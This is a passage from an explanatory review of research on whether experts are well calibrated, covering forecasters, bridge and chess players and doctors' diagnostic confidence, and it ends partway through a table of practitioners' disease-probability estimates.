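| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

A well-calibrated person would expect three of their four ranges to contain the outcome. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 for the numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople. The experts were overconfident, but much less so than the laypeople, and differences in age and gender didn't explain the gap. When Recchia and colleagues pooled each group's ranges into a single probability distribution, the experts also had a better continuous ranked probability score than the numerate laypeople on all four questions.

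The gap was much larger than in McKenzie and colleagues' study, probably because many laypeople's estimates were so far off that a range of ordinary width would miss the true value. On the worldwide death rate, the typical expert was wrong by a factor of two and the typical layperson by a factor of nine. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have known the preliminary estimates of the death rate already available. Their higher hit rates could therefore come largely from better estimates rather than from a better sense of how wrong they might be.

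The study is better evidence about the difference between experts and the public than about how overconfident experts are in general. All four questions concerned one pandemic, and they were linked, so someone who underestimated how far the virus would spread would tend to be wrong about both infections and deaths. Even good forecasters will look overconfident if an event turns out worse than nearly everyone had reason to expect. But both groups faced the same surprise, so it can't easily explain why one did better.

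Recchia and colleagues also recruited the experts through social media and gave participants little incentive to be accurate. They asked for a best estimate before the range, which tends to keep the range close to that estimate. More careful questioning might have raised everyone's hit rate. In a separate British survey from March 2020, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, healthcare workers' predictions were better than other people's but still far from what happened.

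### Confidence in wrong answers

A hit rate shows how often experts are right, but not whether they can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) examined this by comparing people's confidence in their right and wrong answers. The participants were experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. They answered true-or-false questions, which included the false statements that the average air temperature had risen by about 3.1°C in the past 100 years and that a p-value of 0.03 means the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true.

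The experts were less overconfident overall than the nonexperts and more confident when they were right. But they were at least as confident as the nonexperts when they were wrong.

These findings are compatible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an expert gets 85% of the answers right and is 90% confident in the right answers and 80% confident in the wrong ones. The expert's average confidence is 88.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. A novice gets 60% right and is 75% confident when right and 70% confident when wrong. The novice's average confidence is 73%, which is 13 points too high. The expert is much less overconfident overall than the novice, but states wrong answers with more confidence.

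Well-calibrated people can still make confident mistakes. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but is also 90% sure of every wrong answer. Well-calibrated people who know more are more confident on average, including in some of the answers they get wrong.

Han and Dunning also found that the experts' resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures discrimination, was low and similar to the nonexperts'. But an expert with the same resolution as a novice may be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because accuracy limits resolution. On a quiz that scores whether the chosen answer is correct, resolution can't exceed accuracy times one minus accuracy. This limit is 0.24 for someone who gets 60% right and only 0.09 for someone who gets 90% right.

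The results for questions of similar difficulty are harder to dismiss. Dinerstein (2024), in *'Trust Me, I'm an Expert'*, reports that once Han and Dunning accounted for difficulty, the experts were no longer better calibrated than the nonexperts and were more overconfident. The John Templeton Foundation, in *the overconfidence game*, likewise attributes the experts' lower overall overconfidence to the fact that they answered more questions correctly. This agrees with Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's result for the psychology students.

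One possible reason is that the exams people take to become experts reward correct answers and often don't penalize wrong ones, so a student loses nothing by answering confidently. Experts may also spend most of their working day on problems that are easy for them, which gives them little practice at noticing when a problem is hard.

Researchers can also test people by asking how familiar they are with a list of terms, some of which don't exist. Psychologists call claiming to know the invented terms overclaiming. *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes experiments in which people who thought they knew a lot about finance were the most likely to claim knowledge of fictitious financial terms. The same happened with biology, literature, philosophy and geography. Even after a warning that some terms would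 be made up, self-proclaimed experts were more likely to claim that they knew them.

Those experiments concerned people who felt like experts, whereas *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) separated that feeling from real expertise. Overclaiming decreased with real expertise but increased with self-perceived expertise. Real expertise also reduced overclaiming more among people who thought of themselves as experts.

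The two tests involve different kinds of error, which may explain why this seems to conflict with Han and Dunning's finding that experts are confident in their mistakes. An economist who knows the vocabulary of finance can notice that a term doesn't belong to it. The false statement about p-values is a common misunderstanding that people can pick up while studying statistics, and those who do will probably feel as sure of it as of the things they learned correctly. Knowledge may therefore protect people much less against errors that are common within their field than against claims that are foreign to it.

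Participants in overclaiming studies rate their familiarity with a term and don't give a probability that can be checked, so the studies don't measure calibration. The results do suggest that someone's own view of their expertise is a poor guide to how far to trust them. *Between Confidence and Clarity* (2026), a study of consumers' choices, similarly notes that how well people think they understand a subject can vary independently of how well they actually understand it.

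### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they ask different kinds of questions. Two-choice quizzes tend to favor experts more than range questions do, because experts can use their extra knowledge to give narrower ranges instead of ranges that contain the right answer more often. Experts can still do better on range questions when novices are very wrong, as many were about COVID-19 death rates.

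Calibration also depends on how people express their uncertainty. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes a forecasting experiment in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. Some apparent differences between professions could come from the answer format, since bookmakers are used to odds and most doctors are not.

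The difficulty of the questions can reverse a result. Suppose an expert and a novice both follow the pattern from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study. On a hard quiz, the expert gets 78% right and is well calibrated, while the novice gets 55% right and is overconfident by about 14 points. On an easier quiz, the novice gets 78% right and is well calibrated, while the expert gets 95% right and is underconfident by about ten points. From the same two people, a researcher using the hard quiz would conclude that expertise improves calibration, and one using the easier quiz would conclude that expertise worsens it.

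Researchers disagree about who counts as an expert. In their review *Are experts overconfident?*, Sanchez and Dunning (2023) found that studies variously choose experts by years of experience, by job title or degree, or by scores on a knowledge test. Experts were overprecise under every definition. Those chosen by experience or title usually overestimated how often they were right, but results for those chosen by knowledge were mixed. The few studies of overplacement tended to find that experts ranked themselves too low.

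We would expect the mixed results for people chosen by knowledge if accuracy drives much of the effect. Luck also makes high scorers look better than they are if researchers use the same test to choose the experts and to measure their confidence. Choosing experts by professional title avoids that problem but doesn't guarantee competence. Wright and colleagues examined nine studies comparing experts' and laypeople's judgments of risk and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate. If people with a title are no better at a task than anyone else, we can learn little about the effects of competence from their calibration on it.

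However, changing the definition of an expert doesn't always change the result. Dinerstein reports that Han and Dunning got much the same results when they defined experts by years of experience.

### What quizzes leave out

Most of these studies measured what people know about a field, and few measured judgments that people make as part of their work. A student knows more about their university than an outsider does, but has probably never had to estimate the share of freshmen who live off campus. McKenzie and colleagues make the same point about their own study. An IT professional who estimates project costs every month might have learned how wrong those estimates tend to be, but the study would not have measured that.

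A quiz also forces people to answer. At work, professionals can look something up, ask a colleague, order a test or pass the case to someone else. Wright and colleagues suggest that experts should be able to tell the questions they can answer from those they can't. A doctor who refers every puzzling case to a specialist could be well calibrated on the remaining cases and badly overconfident on a quiz that includes the puzzling ones. The quiz would accurately measure the doctor's confidence in hard cases, but not how often that confidence affects patients.

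Experts may also have more at stake at work than in a quiz. Rutgers University's *Expertise as a Liability?* describes research by Kim and Kang in which experts who learned that a prediction was wrong tended to become overconfident in later ones. The researchers attribute this to a threat to their identity as experts. The tendency weakened when experts first did a short exercise to affirm their values, such as writing about what mattered to them. An anonymous quiz with no feedback poses little threat of this kind, so it could make experts look better calibrated than they would be after a public mistake.

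Researchers have long disagreed about how much can be learned about professional skill from laboratory results. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, contrast psychologists who study judgment and tend to be skeptical of experts with researchers such as Gary Klein, who takes a more positive view of experts' abilities. An expert can be very good at recognizing what is happening but poor at judging how likely it is, so evidence of skill at work doesn't show whether experts are well calibrated.

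Studies closer to professional practice also find overconfidence. Lin and Bier, whose work Recchia and colleagues summarize, analyzed about 5,000 ranges given with 90% confidence in 27 studies. Most of the studies were applied research in which experienced professionals judged important problems in their own fields. In all 27 studies, the ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time on average. But the amount of overconfidence varied a lot, and the professionals were underconfident on some questions.

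Wright and colleagues argue that this variation depends largely on whether people can learn from experience. They expect good calibration when professionals have plenty of relevant data, make their forecasts in a familiar form and regularly find out what happened.

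## Professions that get fast feedback

Weather forecasters get faster feedback than almost any other profession. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow finds out within about a day whether it rained, and makes hundreds more forecasts like it every year. American forecasters have given the public rain probabilities nationwide since 1965 (Winkler and Murphy, 1975, *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*).

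In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler looked at several US programs and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips agreed in a 1981 review (abstract reproduced by Daily Speculations), calling weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and most other people poorly calibrated. They also noted that forecasters typically have several years of experience in assessing probabilities, which is different from experience with the weather.

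### Thirteen million rain forecasts

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million rain forecasts from the National Weather Service, the Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a private company. The forecasts covered 734 American weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010.

Most of the National Weather Service's probabilities failed Bickel and colleagues' calibration test, but the test was very strict. A stated probability f passed only if the share of rainy periods was within 2.576 × √(f(1 − f)/N) of f, where N is the number of forecasts of that probability. With 10,000 forecasts of 50%, the allowed error was only 1.3 percentage points. Among next-day forecasts for the warm half of the year, 10% and 90% passed, and 20% and 30% came very close. Rain was somewhat more common than forecast for probabilities from 40%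 to 80%, and adding five percentage points to each would have improved them. Few of the professionals in the studies of 90% ranges were nearly this well calibrated.

Bickel and colleagues report a skill score, which is the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the score from always stating the base rate. In the cool half of the year, the National Weather Service's skill score fell from 47% for forecasts made one day ahead to 41% at two days and 33% at three. Nearly all of this decline was in discrimination, while the penalty for miscalibration hardly changed.

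The forecasters knew less about the third day than about the first, and their forecasts became less extreme to match. They were about as well calibrated on the days they found harder to predict, so greater accuracy can't be the whole reason rain forecasters are well calibrated. People taking quizzes adjust their confidence much less to the difficulty of the questions, which produces the hard-easy effect.

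The National Weather Service's forecasts did have a growing bias toward dry weather. Three days ahead in the cool season, the average forecast chance of rain was 17%, but it rained 22% of the time. Some of this bias may come from Bickel and colleagues counting blank forecasts as 0%, because the Service usually didn't display chances below 20%.

The Weather Channel's forecasts were worse, partly because of its own policies. When it gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, which was more often than when it said 80%. It also avoided saying 50%, because it believed viewers would think the forecasters didn't know. But a 50% forecast is informative, because it is more than twice the usual chance of rain.

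Its forecasters rarely adjusted the computer's output for more than six days ahead. Eight days ahead, the most common forecast was a 60% chance of rain, although it rained only 22% of the time after that forecast, and the eight-day forecasts scored worse than the base rate would have. However hard the weather was to predict, forecasters could have matched the base rate's score by giving the base rate every time. The outcomes were available every day, but evidently no one had used them to correct the forecasts. Bickel and colleagues note that a correction based on their results would have given even these forecasts a positive skill score.

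### Tornadoes

Rare events are a harder test. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 regions of the United States, and he reported that 95.6% to 98.6% of them were correct. A critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* recounts.

A century later, forecasters still usually gave yes-or-no forecasts of rare and severe weather, and predicted it too often. *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events* argues that this served neither the public nor forecasters, who should give probabilities instead. A yes-or-no warning combines a belief about the weather with a decision about which mistake would be worse. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of a tornado may sensibly warn people anyway, and many such warnings will be false alarms even if the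 20% is right.

In *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches*, Vescio and Thompson (2001) tested probability forecasts at the US Storm Prediction Center. Before the center issued each of 166 storm watches in 1997 and 1998, they wrote down the chance of at least one tornado in the watch area, choosing from 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. When they said 50%, a tornado occurred 47% of the time. The reliability term of their Brier score was 0.004, close to the perfect score of 0.

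There were only 68 forecasts of 50%, so chance could have moved that figure by about 12 points either way. Vescio and Thompson were also the only forecasters, and they took part only when they had time. They were better at calibration than at discrimination. Tornadoes occurred in 63 of the 166 areas, so always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.24. Their score of 0.19 was about 19% better, compared with 36% for the National Weather Service's next-day rain forecasts in the warm season.

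Tornadoes weren't rare within these areas, since the center issues watches only where it expects severe storms. The forecasters did much worse at predicting strong tornadoes, which were rare even there. They predicted that the worst tornado would be a strong one in 52 areas, but strong tornadoes hit only eight of those, and 21 had no tornado at all. Vescio and Thompson expect this to remain difficult until scientists understand better how tornadoes form. The forecasters chose a category of strength instead of giving a probability, so the result shows a lack of knowledge and a tendency to predict the worse category too often. It doesn't show how they would have done if they had given the chance of a strong tornado as a number.

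### Bridge players

The other famous example comes from the card game bridge. Two pairs of players bid for the right to play the hand, and the winning pair's final bid becomes the contract, a commitment to take a certain number of tricks. One of them, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards. A bold contract is worth bidding only if it is likely enough to succeed, so players have to judge its chances, though they rarely put a number on them.

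In a 1987 study, the psychologist Gideon Keren asked bridge players to estimate, before play began, the probability that the declarer would make the contract. Top players were very well calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. This is one of the few comparisons in which experts and novices made a judgment that is part of the activity itself and both learned the outcome within minutes.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the task with 190 players, who made 2,318 forecasts at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw. Contracts the players thought had almost no chance succeeded about 40% of the time, and those they thought almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time.

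Krawczyk and Wilamowski also tested whether the players weren't trying. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players received a fixed prize of 100 złoty, about 23 euros. At the other two, the prize ranged from nothing to 200 złoty depending on the player's Brier score. Tying the prize to the score made no difference to the forecasts. The players' hopes didn't seem to matter either, since declarers and their opponents gave similar probabilities.

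Some of the errors could be noise, since the players had little practice giving their judgments as percentages. Tournament players also tend to play the same deals at many tables, so one unlucky layout can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. But the gap between 75% and near certainty is large. These amateurs had seen the results of many contracts and still had not learned how often a "certain" one fails.

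Gamblers at a racetrack also get clear results within minutes, and have money at stake. Their bets set the odds, which imply a probability for each horse. Odds of 4 to 1, for example, imply a 20% chance, before the track takes its cut. In 1949, Richard Griffith compared such odds with results at American racetracks and found that bettors overrated horses with little chance and underrated favorites. This shows that a bias can persist despite explicit numbers, quick results and money at stake, especially for unlikely events. But the odds combine the bets of a whole crowd, so they don't show how well calibrated any one gambler is.

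### What the good cases have in common

Psychologists usually attribute the good calibration of forecasters and bridge players to the conditions they work in: many similar cases, explicit probabilities, and quick, unambiguous outcomes. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites both groups as clues to which environments encourage and reward good calibration.

James Shanteau argued in 1992 that experts' performance depends largely on the task, and that they do better where cases repeat and feedback is available. Kahneman and Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), despite opposite starting points. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan and were right to use it, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment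 is predictable enough to learn from and the expert has had the chance to learn from it.

These are conditions for skill, which does not guarantee calibration. Kahneman and Klein warn that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain that he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, yet he felt just as certain about the next candidate he met. His certainty came from his impression of the person in front of him, and the feedback he got was a statistic about many candidates.

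That difference is central to Koehler, Brenner and Griffin's explanation of miscalibration. In a 2002 review of experts' judgments in several professions, they found a common tendency to base probabilities on how strongly the evidence in the present case points to an outcome. The experts gave too little weight to the base rate and to how well this kind of evidence usually predicts the outcome. *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments* (Brenner, Griffin and Koehler, 2012) describes the same pattern.

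Suppose an analyst says there is an 80% chance that a company's shares will rise whenever its sales look strong. The correct answer comes from multiplying the odds implied by the base rate by how many times more common strong sales are among companies whose shares then rise than among the rest:

| Share of stocks that rise | Strong sales are more common before a rise by a factor of | Correct probability | Analyst's probability |
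|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 4 | 31% | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 94% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | 80% |

The analyst reasons the same way throughout, but is well calibrated in the first row, far too optimistic in the second, too cautious in the third and overconfident in the fourth. On this account, a profession may be well calibrated mainly because its habits of judgment happen to suit its base rates and evidence. The last row is also an example of the hard-easy effect, because weak evidence makes a question hard.

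The account doesn't predict that feedback will eliminate miscalibration. In a 2005 experiment by Brenner and colleagues, participants saw figures for a series of imaginary companies and found out after each one whether its shares rose. They then gave probabilities for new companies, and earned more if they were better calibrated. They learned the base rate accurately and could report it when asked, but they only partly adjusted their probabilities for it. They didn't adjust at all for how well the figures predicted the outcome, which they had hardly noticed. So people can have quick feedback, explicit probabilities and a financial incentive and still be miscalibrated in a predictable way.

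An experiment of this kind gives people much less practice than a career does. But rain forecasters also have help that the participants lacked. Meteorologists at the Weather Channel, for example, receive computer guidance based on weather models, statistics and the historical climate, so they have the base rate before they forecast. That help may explain much of their good calibration.

### Chess players and their ratings

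Chess players get nearly ideal feedback. Every tournament game changes a player's Elo rating, a public number that predicts results. The larger the gap between two players' ratings, the more points the stronger one should score. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players in 22 countries, who had been playing in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The typical gap between the ability they claimed and their actual rating was large: they put themselves an average of 89 points too high. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve.

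Under the Elo formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent is expected to score about 63% of the available game points. Heck told the APS Observer, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, how he would feel about facing someone 89 points stronger: "I would not feel good about that match."

Some players' ratings haven't caught up with their recent improvement, and the 11.3% figure doesn't fully rule out this explanation. If a game can move a rating by at most 20 points, someone who is 89 points underrated needs about 25 games to close half of the gap, and many amateurs play fewer than that in a year. But most players can't be underrated in this way, because two players with the same rating can't both be right to expect 63% of the points when they meet.

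The study measures whether players overestimate their own ability, not whether their probabilities match how often events happen. No one asked the players for the chance that a move would work or that a position was won. Heck and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that the top-rated players' views of their own ability matched their ratings. A player could overestimate their own ability and still judge positions very well.

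The study can still show that accurate feedback doesn't automatically correct what people believe. The players knew their ratings and had seen them change after every result, yet they thought the ratings were wrong. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, which Dunning takes as support for the dual burden argument. Regression to the mean probably explains part of this difference, but not why players overestimated themselves by an average of 89 points.

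Other games give similar results. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive bridge players predicted before each session how well they would do and got their results afterwards. They knew how good they were compared with others and remembered their past results without bias, but their predictions were still too high. *Overconfidence in Tournaments* (2010) compared chess with poker, where luck matters more and players know less about their opponents. Both groups overestimated where they would finish. The chess players' forecasts contained some information, and stronger chess players made better forecasts, but the poker players' forecasts were no better than random guesses. This fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition, because people can learn less from results that depend heavily on luck.

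### Skill, feedback or habit

Quick feedback is clearly not enough by itself. Amateur bridge players, racetrack bettors and tournament chess players all get it, yet they are not well calibrated. It may still be necessary, because all the well-calibrated groups had it.

The kind of feedback may matter more than its speed. An amateur bridge player sees that a contract failed but doesn't learn that a quarter of their "certain" contracts fail, because they never wrote the forecasts down. A rain forecaster's probabilities are on record, and the National Weather Service checks them with the Brier score, as Vescio and Thompson mention. The best argument for stating probabilities is that without them, no one can count how often a forecaster's 70% comes true.

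The main evidence that skill matters comes from Keren's top bridge players, who were well calibrated even though they were no more used to stating percentages than the amateurs were. Both groups played the same game and got the same kind of feedback, so skill is the likelier explanation for the difference. But judging the chances of a contract is part of the skill of bridge. A player who keeps bidding contracts that fail will lose points and is unlikely to reach the top, so good calibration may be a cause of success as well as a result of it. Chess players, by contrast, lose nothing by thinking they deserve a higher rating. If this is right, we should expect skilled people to be well calibrated about the judgments that affect their results, but not necessarily about anything else, including their own ability.

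Evidence from rain forecasters suggests that skill, at least in the sense of accuracy, does not explain their calibration, because their forecasts three days ahead were less accurate but still well calibrated. Practice with probabilities, a scored record and computer guidance could each explain this, but the forecasters had all three, so the effects are hard to separate.

None of these studies of professionals and players assigned feedback at random. People chose to become forecasters or to keep playing bridge, and those who were bad at it may have left. A researcher could separate the effects of stating probabilities and getting feedback by giving trainee forecasters the same guidance, randomly choosing which of them state probabilities, and then randomly choosing which of those see their own calibration record. If seeing the record improved calibration, other professions could easily adopt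 the practice. Researchers have run feedback trials with doctors, who often wait much longer than a day to learn whether they were right.

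## Doctors' confidence in their diagnoses

Doctors rarely state probabilities, and they often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right. A patient may recover despite the wrong treatment or go to another hospital. Doctors also differ widely in training, so researchers can give the same cases to people at different stages of their medical careers.

For *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Friedman, Gatti and colleagues wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine to each of 216 participants: 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 72 faculty internists (specialists in adult medicine). Participants listed the diagnoses they thought possible, and an answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis was anywhere on the list.

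Participants rated how likely they would be to seek help with the case, rather than giving probabilities, and Friedman and colleagues took a low rating as a sign of confidence. Confidence and correctness were "aligned" if a confident participant was right or an unsure one was wrong. The first three rows of this table come from the study's abstract and from Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), except for the students' accuracy, which is calculated from the overall figure of 40%. The other rows are calculated from the first three and from how the misaligned cases divided between overconfidence and underconfidence.

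| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Aligned | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Kappa | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Confident but wrong | 5.5% | 15% | 13% |
| Unsure but right | 16.5% | 22% | 23% |
| Correct when confident | about 63% | about 59% | about 68% |
| Correct when unsure | about 19% | about 35% | about 38% |

The students got about three quarters of the cases wrong, so a student who felt unsure about every case would have been aligned on 74% of them, only 4 points below the students' actual 78%. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the cases were beyond the students and that the students knew it. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. All three groups had low kappa scores, and the faculty did no better than the students.

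Faculty were confident in about 40% of cases and students in about 15%, but when they were confident, both groups were right about equally often. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their experts used their extra knowledge to give narrower ranges, which contained the right answer about as often as novices' ranges did. More experienced doctors seem to be confident more often, but their confidence doesn't seem to be much more reliable.

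All three groups were unsure and right more often than confident and wrong. Friedman and colleagues call being unsure and right underconfidence, but a doctor who is 80% sure of a diagnosis may still sensibly ask for a second opinion. The study therefore provides evidence about discrimination but very little about calibration.

### Confidence that hardly falls

In a 2013 study described in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists two easier written cases and two harder ones. The doctors saw each case in stages, from the patient's history to the test results. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

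The doctors diagnosed 55% of the easier cases correctly and 6% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

We can't say how overconfident the doctors were, because they didn't rate their confidence on a probability scale. A doctor who writes down 6 may mean "this is clearly my best guess", which can be true of a diagnosis with a 30% chance of being right. Treating the ratings as percentages, so that 7.2 means 72%, would make the doctors overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

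The small fall in confidence is better evidence of a problem, because it depends less on how the ratings are interpreted. On any reading of the scale, the ratings could be well calibrated only if a drop of 0.8 points meant going from being right more than half the time to almost never being right. The doctors noticed some of the difficulty, since they asked for more reference materials on the harder cases. But more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could stop a doctor from finding a mistake.

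### How the choice of cases affects the result

A case that 94% of internists get wrong is very unusual. Researchers and teachers like such cases because they are instructive, but these cases make doctors look more overconfident than they are with ordinary patients.

Suppose 100 patients come to a clinic with the same initial symptoms. Ninety have a common disease and ten have a rare one. A doctor who gives a 90% chance of the common disease every time is perfectly calibrated. A researcher then writes up ten of these patients for a study, including five with the rare disease. The doctor is still 90% confident each time but is right only half the time, and so appears overconfident by 40 percentage points.

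Difficult cases would produce a similar result even without this kind of selection, because of the hard-easy effect. Friedman and colleagues made their cases harder by often leaving out biopsies and scans that a doctor at work could order and that would have led straight to the diagnosis.

Residents did much better in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, which followed 55 medical cases. They reached the same diagnosis as the senior physician in 93% of cases. When they had suspected the final diagnosis from the start, they rated it "practically certain" about two thirds of the time. The 93% may overstate their accuracy, since two doctors can agree on a wrong diagnosis. Even so, a doctor who usually feels certain is much better calibrated on cases like these than on the harder ones in Meyer and colleagues' study.

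Easy questions can make doctors look underconfident. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a 2026 survey of 206 anesthesiology residents, residents answered 81% of questions correctly but marked only 64% of their answers as confident. The survey reports this as underconfidence of about 17 points. The gap isn't a calibration error in the usual sense, because a resident who is 80% sure of every answer could reasonably mark all of them as confident, or none of them.

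Doctors do seem to have some idea of when they are wrong. The residents discriminated well between their right and wrong answers, getting 91% right when they were confident and 63% when they were not. But half of them were confident about at least one wrong answer, and most of the questions concerned points critical to safety. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with internal medicine residents, also found clearly higher confidence in correct diagnoses than in incorrect ones.

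### Dermatologists and their students

Few clinical studies compare levels of experience and also ask for confidence as a percentage. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) did both in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*. They showed photographs of skin conditions to 14 medical students, 31 dermatology residents and 24 board-certified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses and gave their confidence on a scale from 33% (the chance of guessing correctly) to 100%. Biopsies had confirmed the true diagnoses.

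| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 14.8 points | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Correlation of confidence with correctness | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Correlation of confidence with choosing to act | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The second row measures discrimination, using a correlation called gamma. A gamma of 0.35 means that when the same person gave a right answer and a wrong answer with different levels of confidence, the right answer had the higher confidence about 68% of the time. For the students the figure was about 54%, barely better than chance.

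The students were less accurate than the residents and dermatologists, so the hard-easy effect could explain much of their extra overconfidence. Comparing the residents with the dermatologists is fairer, because their accuracy didn't differ significantly. Their overconfidence didn't differ significantly either. The dermatologists' discrimination was somewhat better, but with so few participants this could be due to chance.

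The clearest difference between residents and dermatologists was that dermatologists' decisions about whether to do nothing, order tests, consult a colleague or treat the patient followed their confidence much more closely. Experience may therefore teach doctors to act on their doubts even if it doesn't make their confidence ratings more accurate. But matching decisions to confidence protects patients only if the confidence is reliable. Across the groups, participants were 69% confident and 63% correct on the ten melanomas, and in 12% of those cases they missed the cancer and chose to do nothing.

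Dermatologists in a study by Helm and colleagues made diagnoses without seeing the patient, asking about the history or examining the skin with a magnifying instrument, all of which they would normally do. They were right about 80% of the time on their quickest answers and 50% on their slowest, and their confidence also fell as they took longer. A dermatologist who notices this hesitation in a clinic can get more information.

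Senior doctors can also be more confident without being better calibrated. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, published in July 2026, consultants reported average confidence of 92%, compared with 75% for residents and fellows. That gap is justified only if the consultants' accuracy is also about 17 percentage points higher.

### Records from practice

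Studies of real patients avoid the problem of handpicked cases. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981; reprinted 2009) reports on doctors at an outpatient clinic who estimated the chance of pneumonia while treating patients who might have it. The doctors' estimates were too high, but they could tell which symptoms were better evidence of pneumonia, and they seemed to use the base rate correctly.

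These doctors had much of the knowledge needed for good probabilities but used numbers that were too high. Recalibration can correct this kind of error without teaching anyone more medicine, and correcting it would matter in practice because doctors act on their estimates. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found that most doctors appeared to treat a patient as having pneumonia once their estimate of the chance passed a threshold. The thresholds differed widely, so two doctors who agreed on the chance of pneumonia could still treat the same patient differently.

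Autopsies provide a more definitive answer, but only for patients who die. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, reviewed the records of an intensive care unit where 270 patients died in two years. Pathologists had examined 126 of them. The researchers sorted the diagnoses made before death into three levels of certainty and compared them with the autopsy findings. *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), a conference abstract on the same patients, gives the fuller results:

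| Certainty before death | Autopsy fully confirmed the diagnosis | Autopsy found an error that treatment might have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 8.7% |
| Minor uncertainty | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Major uncertainty | 34.2% | 10.5% |

Doctors' certainty probably carried some information about what the autopsy would find, although Podbregar and colleagues concluded that no level of certainty could predict it. They report no significant differences between the groups, but their percentages imply that autopsies fully confirmed 35 of 58, 12 of 30 and 13 of 38 diagnoses. A standard chi-squared test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.03. There were only 12 potentially treatable errors in total, too few to tell whether they were rarer when doctors were certain.

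Diagnoses made with "complete certainty" were fully confirmed only 60% of the time, which still looks like serious overconfidence, though some of the gap comes from the strict definition of a confirmed diagnosis. A diagnosis did not count as fully correct if the autopsy revealed another active condition, even one that would probably not have changed the treatment. The patients were also unrepresentative, because people who are diagnosed correctly are more likely to survive, and patients with uncertain diagnoses were more likely to have an autopsy. Finally, the certainty levels came from medical records. Meyer told CRICO that medical researchers have often tried to infer confidence from a doctor's notes, whereas psychologists ask people how confident they are.

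### Overestimating disease

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 American primary care practitioners to estimate the chance of disease in four common situations before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. They compared these estimates with the best published evidence. The practitioners included 290 residents, 202 attending physicians, who have finished their training, and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The table gives the median estimates for residents and attending physicians in eight of the twelve comparisons.

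| Estimate | Evidence | Residents | Attending physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before an X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 85% |
| Pneumonia, after a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 60% | 50% |
| Breast cancer, before a mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 2% |
| Breast cancer, after a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 60% | 50% |
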